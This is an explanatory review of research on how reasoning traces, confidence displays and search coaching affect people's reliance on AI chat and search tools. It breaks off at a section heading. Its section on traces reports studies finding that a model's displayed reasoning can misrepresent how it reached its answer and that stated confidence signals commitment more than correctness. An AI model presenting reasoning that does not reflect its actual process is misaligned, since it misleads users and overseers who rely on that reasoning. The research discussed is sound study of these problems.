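# How displayed reasoning and confidence affect user reliance in AI search and chat

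## What interfaces show and how reliance is measured

AI search and chat tools answer questions in ordinary language. Most of them run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Many current models are reasoning models, which produce working text before answering. An interface can show the user some of that text, a confidence score, links to sources, or comments on how the user has been searching.

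Displayed reasoning and confidence are supposed to help people decide what to believe. To test whether they do, researchers show people answers already known to be right or wrong, vary what appears beside them, and record which answers people accept. The results depend a good deal on how each display is produced and how the researchers measure reliance.

### Kinds of display

A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer and that the interface shows to the user. It can run to thousands of words and include false starts. A reasoning summary is a shortened, rewritten version shown in place of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer exists.

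Reasoning traces, summaries of traces and explanations written afterwards look much alike on screen, as a few paragraphs of plausible working next to an answer, but they have different origins. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used all three in an experiment at Arizona State University, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 produced the traces and answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini condensed the traces into summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote explanations for R1's answers, so the traces were the only texts participants read that had played any part in generating the answers.

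A confidence display is any number, label, colour or wording that indicates how sure the system is. A hedge is a confidence display in the wording of the answer itself ("I'm not sure, but..."). Sources are links or quotations that point to material outside the answer. Verification means checking the answer against something other than the system's own output, and sources make this possible only for users who follow them up. Explicit feedback is information about the user's own query or search behaviour, whether an answer was correct, or how other users rated it. To give it, a system needs a log of the user's searches, an answer key or a pool of ratings. Feedback on searching may also remedy functional fixedness, the tendency to use a new tool only in the ways learned from older ones.

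### What products showed in late 2026

The leading commercial developers do not release the full reasoning trace. OpenAI states in developer documentation covering its GPT-6.2 Astra model that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. The response includes a summary of the reasoning only if the developer requests one. In the documentation's sample, which asks for the capital of France, the answer is six words long and the summary is a short first-person paragraph describing the question as straightforward and setting out a plan to keep the reply brief.

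Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page current in November 2026, says the reasoning text that Claude models display is "never the raw chain of thought". It is a summary written by a different model from the one answering. By default, newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, in a version from August 2026, defines thought summaries as an abbreviated output of the model's thinking process and says they are available for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's Agent Studio, a workspace for developers, shows them in a panel that the user can expand.

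Most of this documentation describes what developers receive through an API, which lets their software call a model. Users see only what the developer passes on, which may be nothing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list two changes from October that affect what users can see in the ChatGPT app. GPT-6 can begin answering while it is still reasoning or using tools. Users of GPT-6 Pro can also open a completed task and see what each of several parallel agents did, though this shows the agents' actions more than their reasoning.

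Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the main exception. DeepSeek R1 shows users the full trace, which is why experimenters so often choose it. Accounts conflict on whether gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, also shows the full trace. A developer in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a 2025 thread on the company's forum, reported full access to its reasoning text. Palod and colleagues instead describe what it shows as commentary, distinct from the real intermediate tokens. Most users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do not see full traces, so experiments with summaries come closer to their situation than experiments with full traces do.

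Source references also vary in how much work users must do to check them. V7 Labs, a smaller vendor, announced in *GPT-6 Astra, Quoted Sources, and Complete Run Transcripts* (2026) that its source references now show the exact quoted text behind an answer instead of a citation tag. Users can then check the passage without searching the document for it.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The simplest measure of its confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. For example, if the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.7 on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 0.7. Engineers usually rescale these probabilities using a separate set of questions, because the raw values tend to be too high or too low.

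Long answers are harder, since no single token carries the answer. One method that Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, apply to reasoning traces takes the k most probable candidates at each token position i and computes

C(i) = −(1/k) Σ log P_i(j), with j running from 1 to k.

C is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, and low when several candidates are about equally likely. Averaging C over the tokens in a step gives a value for that step. A second method also uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers behind each token, and carries uncertainty about earlier steps into later ones.

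A developer can measure agreement among repeated answers without access to the model's internals. The developer asks the same question ten times, and if eight runs give the same answer, the agreement score is 0.8. This requires ten runs instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 1.0. Gani and colleagues adapt the method to traces by restarting the model ten times from the same point and counting how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

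The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, including those whose makers hide the model's probabilities. Stated confidence is also the confidence measure whose meaning is least clear. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what it tracks.

Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, had models answer questions and then rate their confidence, either on a ten-step labelled scale or from 0 to 100. In a second stage, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to submit it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation. For four non-reasoning models on two benchmarks, rescaled token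 probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.68. When Gemma 4 31B answered a set of professional-level questions, more than 98% of its numerical ratings were exactly 100, so a user shown that number would have learned almost nothing from it.

Stated confidence predicted whether the model would submit or withhold its answer in the second stage much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating scale. Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities. On the labelled scale, the remainder still predicted whether the model would submit the answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (median AUROC 0.49). A displayed "90% sure" is therefore better evidence that the model will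 submit its answer than that the answer is correct.

The results are less one-sided for reasoning models, which matter more for current products. In four of seven comparisons, their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did. This is partly because Kumaran read the probabilities at a single point in or after the reasoning trace, while a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread along the whole trace. Stated confidence still predicted submission better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests. The models in the study, including GPT-4o and a preview of Gemini Flash 3, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to newer models.

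AUROC does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a tool is right on 70 of 100 questions and shows "70%" every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5. The number helps a user decide whether to consult the tool at all, but not find the 30 wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and others that found a similar pattern with people. Confidence scores brought users' trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones within the same confidence band.

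### Why a trace need not describe the computation

A reasoning trace is only loosely comparable to the working a pupil shows a teacher, though it is natural to read it that way. The model computes each token of the trace through many layers of arithmetic, which the trace does not record. The text feeds back into the model as it continues, so it can affect the answer. But it need not include every factor that influenced the answer, and the steps it shows may not be the ones that mattered.

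Evidence has accumulated since 2023 that the reasoning a model displays can differ from how it reached its answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and others that written reasoning can misrepresent what determined a model's prediction. Gani and colleagues point to several later studies in which reasoning traces were only weakly coupled to the process that produced the answer. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which traces did not have to make sense to a reader for the model to reach correct answers.

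The tone of a reasoning trace is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. Gani and colleagues had a judge model score how decisively each step was worded, from 0 to 1, and checked the scores against human ratings. A small distilled version of DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.67 on a set of legal questions, where it answered 76% correctly, and 0.68 on a set of very hard expert questions, where it answered only 6% correctly.

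Hesitation can also mislead, because training can teach a model to write in a doubtful style without lowering its internal confidence. The same researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, with a version further trained on two million long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, the typical response grew from about 800 tokens to 7,300, and decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 as the text filled with self-questioning and corrections. Internal confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79 when estimated from token probabilities alone, and from 0.84 to 0.89 when the estimate also used hidden states.

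How closely a trace appears to match a model's internal confidence depends, though, on how that confidence is estimated. Across the study's models, the decisiveness of a trace correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but at only 0.10 with the estimate from repeated sampling. The models were also mostly small by current standards.

A summary is one step further from the model's computation than the trace is. Even an accurate summary lacks whatever the trace left out, and a second model selects which of the trace's doubts and dead ends to keep.

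A trace can still be useful to a user. If it contains a multiplication, the reader can redo it, and an error is a reason to doubt the answer regardless of how the model computed it. Lim and colleagues take this view and treat displayed reasoning as an interface, to be judged by whether people can inspect it. They showed 50 participants reasoning in six formats, from a bare answer to plans and lists of subproblems. One format showed the majority answer from several runs with an agreement score. All six formats reached the correct answer on every problem, and the researchers then planted a single error in each of 42 traces. Participants preferred the formats built around plans and subproblems, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step text. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on sound reasoning, and to high trust with little willingness to check.

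### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

That mismatch is one reason to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is what users say or feel about a system's reliability, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether users accept an answer, change their own to match it, or act on it. A display can raise one without changing the other.

Overreliance means accepting an incorrect answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones.

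Experiments measure reliance in several ways. The most direct is to ask users whether the system's answer is correct and compare their replies with the truth. Other experiments collect the user's own answer first, then show the system's answer and allow a revision. For numerical questions, this gives a measure called weight on advice, the fraction of the distance towards the advice that the user moves. Someone who guesses 40, sees 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. Critics object that this weight would be the same whether the true value were 60 or 20, so it shows how much the advice influenced the user but not whether that influence was deserved.

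An error rate can measure either the share of wrong answers that users accepted or the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues use the second measure and call it false trust. It depends on how often the system errs as well as on how people judge its answers, so false-trust figures from tools of different accuracy are not directly comparable.

### An example with 100 answers

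A display can change reliance by making people more inclined to accept answers in general, or by making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection theory, the first is a change in bias and the second is a change in sensitivity. Either can raise the number of correct judgements, so that number alone doesn't show which one changed.

In an invented case with 100 answers, 80 are right. With no display, users accept 64 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. They therefore judge 72 answers correctly, accepting 64 right ones and rejecting 8 wrong ones. A persuasive display raises acceptance of both kinds, to 76 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A discriminating display leaves acceptance of right answers at 64 and cuts acceptance of wrong ones to 4. The lower half of the table shows the results at the same acceptance rates when only 50 of the 100 answers are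 right.

| | No display | Persuasive display | Discriminating display |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80 of 100 answers right** | | | |
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| Correct judgements | 72 | 78 | 80 |
| **50 of 100 answers right** | | | |
| Right answers accepted | 40 | 47.5 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| Correct judgements | 60 | 52.5 | 80 |

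When 80 of the 100 answers are right, the persuasive display scores 78, nearly as high as the discriminating display's 80. But users of the persuasive display accept 90% of the errors, up from 60% with no display, while users of the discriminating display accept 20%. The scores are close despite this difference because right answers are so common that accepting more of everything raises the total. Someone who accepted all 100 answers unread would also score 80.

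With 50 right answers the same persuasive display does harm, pulling correct judgements down from 60 to 52.5. The turning point is easy to find. If p is the share of right answers, a is the rate at which users accept right answers and b the rate at which they accept wrong ones, then the share of correct judgements is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

The persuasive display raises a by 0.15 and b by 0.30, so it helps only when 0.15p > 0.30(1 − p), which means the system must be right more than two thirds of the time. The gap between a and b, which does not depend on p, is 20 percentage points with no display, 5 with the persuasive display and 60 with the discriminating one.

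Many experiments make the system wrong half the time. Palod and colleagues, who gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, explain why. When a system is nearly always right, users who believe everything do well, so every display seems to work. With an even split, researchers can tell when a display merely persuades users to accept answers, whether right or wrong. But the even split also makes such a display look more harmful than it would be in a tool that is right nine times in ten, so separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers are more useful than a combined figure. Even these rates may not apply to a more accurate tool, because people may accept answers at different rates once they notice how seldom it errs.

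The total also gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and dismissing a right one. At 80% accuracy, users accept 12 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones with the persuasive display. If acting on a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as dismissing a right one, as it easily could be with a drug dose, users would be better off without the display.

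## Search habits that people carry into ChatGPT

Chat users can ask again as well as accept or reject an answer, and what they ask for depends partly on what they think the tool can do. Someone who has typed keywords into Google for twenty years may treat ChatGPT as another search box and never ask it to question a plan. *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025) looked for such habits in 450 people's conversations with ChatGPT. It did not test displays of reasoning, confidence or feedback, but it recorded the behaviour that some of these displays are meant to change.

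### From candles to chatbots

The idea that a tool's familiar use can hide its other uses comes from Karl Duncker, a psychologist in Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s. *Thinking Outside of the Box* (Behrens, 2003) describes his best-known experiment, now usually called the candle problem. Duncker put three candles, some thumbtacks and three small cardboard boxes on a table among many other objects, and asked people to mount the candles on a door at eye level. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People who found the boxes full of tacks, matches and candles had more trouble than those who found them empty. Duncker concluded that preconceptions about what a thing is for can double the time it takes to solve a problem, and he called the effect functional fixedness.

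Duncker decided which group saw the boxes in use, so he could attribute the difference between the groups to what they had seen. *Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* also reports a controlled experiment. Chimpanzees that had solved one problem with a tool were less efficient than a control group at a second problem, which required a new use of the same tool. The effect was still there nine months later.

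Liu and colleagues asked people how often they used AI chatbots, search engines and voice assistants such as Alexa, then looked for correlations with what those people expected and typed. The researchers could not assign people different amounts of past experience with a tool like Google, so a correlation may reflect a habit carried over from the older tool or something else about its frequent users, such as their age, their job or how carefully they work.

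### How the study worked

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and particularly encouraged people with little or no experience of chatbots to take part. They collected data from 540 people and dropped those who failed attention checks or rushed the questionnaires, leaving 450, with 75 on each of six tasks. In three tasks, participants gave a yes-or-no judgement on whether to use AI in hiring, whether to use surveillance cameras in cities, or whether everyone could live a carbon-neutral life. In the other three, they ranked diets, home insulation materials or asthma apps.

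Before the chat, each participant rated how far ChatGPT could fulfil 18 possible user needs, from finding a known website to checking whether a statement is correct. The chat lasted up to 20 minutes and required at least four prompts. After every response, participants had to record whether it exceeded, met or fell short of their expectations before sending another prompt. A final survey asked how satisfied they were and how well they thought they had done. The analysis includes no independent score for the quality of their decisions.

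The paper reports different figures for participants' experience in its usage table and its text. In the table, 58% had never used ChatGPT or used it less than once a week, and 58% used a search engine at least weekly. In the text, these shares are 37% and 85%. The sizes of the light and frequent user groups are therefore uncertain, and the results on prior experience depend on these answers.

The evidence linking past use to expectations is weak. People who used search engines more expected less of ChatGPT at summarising, and people who used voice assistants more expected less of it at giving step-by-step instructions or assessing a decision. Frequent ChatGPT users expected more of it on social and ethical questions. These correlations were all between 0.09 and 0.13 in size, so past use accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in expectations. Liu and colleagues report that the correlations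 remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. But with 450 people, a correlation of 0.10 has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not remain significant if the correction covered all 18 items.

### How habits showed in the prompts

The groups differed most clearly in how much people changed their prompts from one turn to the next. The researchers converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of consecutive prompts. A value near 1 means two prompts have almost the same meaning, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. The table gives the median for each group.

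| Prior use | Prompts 1 and 2 | Prompts 2 and 3 | Prompts 3 and 4 | Prompts 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | | | | |
| Never or less than weekly | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Weekly or more | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Daily or almost daily | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Search engines** | | | | |
| Never or less than weekly | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Weekly or more | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
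| Daily or almost daily | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Light ChatGPT users changed their prompts less from one to the next than frequent users did. Search engine use showed the opposite pattern, with daily users making the smallest changes to their ChatGPT prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that experience with ChatGPT weakens old habits, while experience with search engines teaches people to refine queries in small steps, which they continue to do in chat.

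Similarity falls between light and weekly ChatGPT users and then levels off, and for three of the four pairs it is slightly higher among daily users than among weekly ones. If experience causes the drop, a modest amount seems to be enough. Among search engine users, the light and weekly groups look much alike, and only the daily group differs. These differences were statistically significant only for the last two pairs, and the final pair excludes everyone who stopped at four prompts.

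A separate measure, the average similarity over a whole session, supports only the ChatGPT result. It falls from 0.155 for light ChatGPT users to 0.114 for weekly users and 0.106 for daily users. For light, weekly and daily search engine users, the figures are 0.145, 0.113 and 0.126. These differences are not significant, and daily users score below light users, yet the paper describes frequent searchers' prompts as more alike.

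Daily search engine users also wrote longer prompts than a keyword habit would suggest, with a median of 60 characters and about 14 seconds spent on each. The people who used search engines least wrote the shortest prompts, at 23 characters and about four different words. Daily searchers seem to have been more deliberate, but this depended on the task. They wrote longer prompts and took more time over them in the yes-or-no tasks, while the ranking tasks showed no significant link between search frequency and prompt length or writing time.

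Low similarity is also an ambiguous sign of flexibility. One of the paper's examples of creative prompting is "What is a smart question about space?", which is unrelated to any of the six tasks. A bored worker who typed such questions to reach the four-prompt minimum would count as highly flexible, while anyone who kept pasting in the task description would count as fixed. Light ChatGPT users' first prompts did stay close to the task text, with a median similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.36 for daily users.

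Liu and colleagues describe frequent voice assistant users as writing commands. These users' prompts had the fewest tentative words ("maybe", "I guess") and conversational fillers. As the chat went on, they also sent more prompts that GPT-4 classified as narrow requests for something specific, while frequent chatbot and search engine users increasingly built on earlier turns. The command-like style is a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers did not count commands directly. The researchers also report that voice assistant users' successive prompts were more alike, although the session averages show no significant difference in similarity or prompt length.

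Some people evidently phrase their queries differently depending on the tool. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) had 22 people answer health questions using a search engine and a GPT-3.5 chatbot shown side by side. Nine of them typed keywords into the search engine and full questions into the chatbot, and two of the nine described this as a deliberate preference. Seeing both tools on one screen may have made their differences more noticeable than in ordinary use.

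### After a disappointing response

After a response that fell short of expectations, participants wrote a longer next prompt with a wider range of words than after one that met or exceeded expectations, but they took no more time to write it. Liu and colleagues think unmet expectations lead users to adapt only to a limited extent, since users may elaborate without changing how they interact with the system. The paper reports that the differences in length and vocabulary were significant, but not how large they were.

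Prompts may have been longer after low-rated responses partly because of who gave the low ratings. Light ChatGPT users rated responses lower than daily users did and also wrote longer prompts (a median of 59 characters against 45). Because the test compared prompts across the whole sample, long prompts would tend to follow low ratings even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Comparing prompts written by the same person would separate this effect from a change in behaviour.

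The compulsory rating may also have contributed. Most chat users never have to decide whether each response was what they expected. Being asked may have made participants notice shortcomings they would otherwise have overlooked. The study had no comparison group that chatted without rating responses.

In everyday use, a bad result prompts people to change their approach only if they notice the problem. In Mayerhofer and colleagues' study, eight participants switched from the search engine to the chatbot because they were unhappy with their results. Participants tended not to leave the chatbot for that reason, because it always produced an answer to the question, though some went back to the search engine to verify an answer. Satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. When the question was whether traction helps low back pain, 59% had the right answer before searching and 14% afterwards, while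 average confidence rose from 2.1 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Most had used both tools, so the chatbot alone doesn't account for the decline. But people who become more confident in a wrong answer have no reason to change their approach.

### Elaborating a request and changing strategy

Search behaviour has several levels, which prompt length cannot capture. Mayerhofer and colleagues describe them using a hierarchy from the information scientist Marcia Bates. A move is a single action or thought, a tactic is one or more moves that advance the search, and a strategy is the plan for the whole search. A user can make many new moves without changing strategy.

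A user who asks ChatGPT which insulation is best and gets a vague reply might then ask it to rank fibreglass, cellulose and foam by cost and energy efficiency. That request is more detailed, but the user still expects a finished verdict. Asking what information about the house would affect the answer, or what evidence would reverse the ranking, gives the system a different task. Such a prompt can be very short ("What did you assume about my house?"), so a study that measures adaptation by prompt length and vocabulary could miss it.

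According to *Idea tactics*, AcaWiki's summary of one of her papers, Bates also listed eleven "pattern breaking" tactics for searchers who are stuck, including reframing the question and shifting to a different aspect of the subject.

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that how users revise a request matters. Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, define a reformulation as making the same request in other words, and a repair as directly correcting a misunderstanding, such as telling the system that you meant JavaScript, not Python. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, applied these categories to 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. About half contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. The friction was productive, leading to clarification, refinement or learning, in 81.5%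 of conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. Reformulations led to unproductive outcomes more often than other responses did.

These figures do not prove that challenging reasoning works better, because an AI model judged which conversations were productive and users may challenge reasoning mainly when they already know the subject. They are still a reason not to dismiss elaboration, since repairs, which include supplying missing information, were productive in 61.8% of cases. Repairs were also more than twice as common as reformulations, so most of these users were not just rewording the same question.

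Liu and colleagues do not regard every fixed habit as a fault. They write that in routine tasks, a familiar approach can save effort by limiting the options a person has to consider. Their figures give some support to slow, careful prompting. Participants who spent longer on each prompt were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.19) and thought they had done better (0.17), while the number of prompts was not correlated with either. The paper reports no link between varied prompts and better results, so its evidence that fixed habits do harm is indirect.

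### What a display would have to reveal

Liu and colleagues propose remedies including real-time feedback, suggested prompts and interactive tutorials, but they tested none of these. Earlier work gives some reason for caution about suggested prompts. In *User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (2024), Bodonhelyi and colleagues showed people templates for rewording their requests. On average, people said they were likely to try the templates, but when asked to apply one, only about half used the keywords of the right template. Other researchers have tested a chatbot that coaches searchers instead of answering their questions.

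To break a search habit, a display would have to reveal a problem that the user has not noticed. A confidence display can do this even when the answer reads well. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested a product search tool that used colour to mark low confidence. Such a colour can also show the user which part of an answer to ask about again. But the user cannot tell from low confidence alone whether the question was vague, the evidence is disputed or the task is beyond the model. Liu and colleagues warn that users may take an incomplete response as a limit of the system, in which case they would have no reason to ask differently.

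A reasoning trace or summary could help here if it included the assumptions behind the answer. A user who reads that the answer assumes a new house in a cold climate knows what to correct. But that correction would only improve the same request. To prompt a change of strategy, the display would have to show another use of the tool when it would help, much as Duncker's empty boxes made it easier to see that a box could serve as a shelf. Explicit feedback suits this purpose better than a confidence score because it concerns the user's own behaviour. An example would be a note that the last three prompts all asked for a ranking and that the model could instead list what would change the ranking.

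Practice may loosen some of these habits without any display. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages that 36 undergraduates wrote or received over an academic year. They conclude that students learn to diagnose and recover from the system's failures through everyday use, without formal teaching, but the study had no comparison group. Liu and colleagues watched each person for a single session, so they could not tell whether the light users would have loosened their habits within a few weeks.

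They suggest that a system should intervene only if it estimates that a habit is doing harm. Their own measure would make that difficult to judge, since a user who sends four similar prompts may be stuck or may be working methodically through a list.

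## A chatbot that coaches searchers instead of answering

A chatbot can coach people in how to search instead of giving them the answer. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested such a coach in a preregistered randomised trial, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The coaching did not significantly improve people's answers, and it took up time they could have spent searching. Lighter forms of guidance have done more to change how people search.

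### The trial's three interfaces

The researchers recruited 261 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and randomly assigned each person one of three health questions. The questions were whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps treat and prevent jet lag, and whether traction helps low back pain. According to Cochrane Reviews, which pool the medical evidence on a treatment, the answer is yes for melatonin and no for the other two. After searching, participants answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each earned £1 for a study expected to last seven minutes.

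The researchers also assigned the interface at random. Eighty-eight people used a plain page of ten search results. Another 81 saw the results below an AI overview that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the result snippets. When a query sought a direct answer to the health question, the researchers' prompt made the model give the wrong one, so people who relied on the overview alone would tend to get the question wrong. The remaining 92 had the same results and overview, plus a chatbot that introduced itself as a Digital Literacy Copilot.

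This coach withheld the answer and taught methods that fact-checkers use. Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what other sources say about it. SIFT breaks this into four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Click restraint means looking through all the results before opening one. Someone who found a clinic's page praising traction might look up the clinic, search for an independent review, and trace the page's claims to the original study.

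The coach had access only to what the user typed into the chat, not to their queries, clicks or search results, so it gave general advice rather than explicit feedback on behaviour. For example, it could recommend checking a second source but could not detect whether the user had opened one.

### Correct answers and pages opened

Because the researchers tested four hypotheses, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four and required a p-value below 0.0125.

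| | Plain results | Wrong AI overview | Wrong overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Average number of queries | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Opened at least one page | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Pages opened, among people who opened any | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
| Pages opened, averaged over everyone | 1.70 | 1.21 | 0.69 |

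The wrong overview cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter of those with plain results (p < 0.001). With the coach added, the odds were about half those with plain results, a difference that was not significant after correction (p = 0.043). Bink and colleagues describe the coached group as matching the plain-results group and suggest that coaching may have offset some of the overview's harm. But the coached group's share of correct answers was 14 percentage points lower, and although that gap could be due to chance, the result doesn't show that the two groups performed equally well.

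The paper reports no test comparing the coached group with the group that had only the overview, which is the comparison that would isolate the effect of coaching. A simple test on the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.24, so the coached group's nine-point advantage is weak evidence that coaching helped.

Neither confidence nor the number of queries differed significantly between the coached and plain-results groups. The paper also reports no significant difference in pages opened, but its averages leave out people who opened none. The overall average of 1.87 pages is the 311 recorded clicks divided by the 166 people who opened at least one page. When everyone is included, as in the last row of the table, coached participants opened fewer than half as many pages as people with plain results. The share of people who opened any page also differed significantly between the interfaces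 (p < 0.001).

### Why coaching displaced searching

In the coached group, 89 of 92 people used the chatbot, and nearly all of them turned to it before searching. Their conversations averaged about five exchanges and took about three minutes of a seven-minute task. Many then answered without opening a page. Across the whole trial, people who opened at least one page were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. Part of that gap comes from the interfaces, since the plain-results group opened the most pages and also never saw a wrong overview.

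Many participants wanted a quick answer. One asked the coach, "Can you tell me?", and another complained, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Some believed it was running searches in the background. They expected it to work like ChatGPT and similar tools, a form of functional fixedness that persisted despite the coach's introduction. Others liked being questioned and said it had made them think about how they searched. Longer conversations were associated with more correct answers, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.105).

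The trial covered one short session on an assigned question. People worried about their own back might have more patience with a coaching chatbot, and repeated use might teach skills that a single session could not.

### Tips that respond to the search

*Seek and You Shall Find* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) describes the same team's next, less demanding approach. In the study, 170 people answered medical questions using either plain search results or the same results plus a sidebar of short, prewritten tips. The user's actions triggered most of the tips. After submitting a first query, users saw suggestions for better ones, such as adding "systematic review". Those who opened no result within 20 seconds saw a tip about reading beyond the snippets, and those who returned from a first page saw advice to compare sources.

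People with the tips opened 2.64 results on average, compared with 1.30 for people without them, and issued 1.96 queries, compared with 1.12. Both differences were significant. But the share who answered correctly was nearly the same, at 73.0% with the tips and 73.2% without. The researchers report slight gains on harder questions and slight losses on easy ones, but the tips group had only 74 people across six questions, or about a dozen per question.

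More reading did not help in the coaching trial, possibly because the search results favored yes, which was the wrong answer to two of the three health questions. About 40% of result snippets gave only a yes, and fewer than 20% gave only a no. Participants clicked first on yes-only snippets 56% of the time and on no-only snippets less than 2% of the time. People who open more pages from such a list may just read the same wrong answer again.

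Convenience also explains part of the rise in queries, because users could run a suggested query with one click, and 17 of the 43 people who expanded the query tip did. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous increase. Queries grew from 3.5 to 4.1 terms after a browser assistant began suggesting them, but users accepted 36% of the suggestions, so the assistant may have written some of the extra words. The study compared the same people before and after, with no control group.

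Reminders to reflect have had less effect on searching than the sidebar did. In *MetaCues*, Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 146 people use an AI search tool to research either a social media ban for under-16s or music during school exams. For half of them, the tool also displayed cues based on their questions, clicks and notes. People who had clicked no sources saw a suggestion to open one, and those who had clicked some saw praise for doing so.

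The cues did not significantly increase the number of queries or sources opened. Queries became more varied on the music topic (p = 0.045) but not significantly on social media. This is weak evidence because the researchers tested eight measures of search behaviour. People who saw cues were more confident in their opinions, but the questions had no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether that confidence was justified. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (Singh, 2025), an earlier experiment with 40 students, found that prompted students explored more broadly and made more follow-up queries, but in that experiment researchers watched each search and sent the prompts by hand.

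### Feedback on the question itself

Users can also get feedback on a question before they send it. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an add-on that checks whether a student's question to a chatbot includes both what the student doesn't know and what kind of help they want, such as a hint or a worked example. If either is missing, the add-on shows a template with options drawn partly from the student's code and chat history. The template appears less often as the student's first drafts improve.

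In a classroom study that preceded the add-on, fewer than a quarter of students' questions named both. The researchers then trained 40 college students to ask specific questions and gave them three web-programming tasks, with the add-on switched on for half of the students. Those with the add-on wrote a higher share of specific questions than those without it (p = 0.001), even counting only first drafts, before the add-on had commented. They also remembered more of the material a week later (p = 0.005).

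This experiment comes closer than the others described here to changing a user's strategy, because asking a chatbot for a hint is a different strategy from asking for the solution. But the students knew that a vague draft would bring up the template, so the experiment does not show whether they would keep asking specific questions without it.

Harvey, Hauff and Elsweiler (2015) did remove the help in an older experiment, *Learning by Example*. They had 91 people search a document collection on six topics. On the first four, two of the three groups saw example queries that worked better than the ones they had just written. On the last two topics, without examples, these two groups' queries had mean scores of 0.10 and 0.06 for average precision, a measure that rises as more relevant documents appear near the top of the results. The group that had never seen examples scored 0.004. The gap was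 much smaller for people's first two queries on each topic, about 0.04 against 0.02.

So the examples improved what people found, at least within one session. The system could produce them only because it already had information about which documents were relevant, which an ordinary search engine lacks.

### The query-length halo

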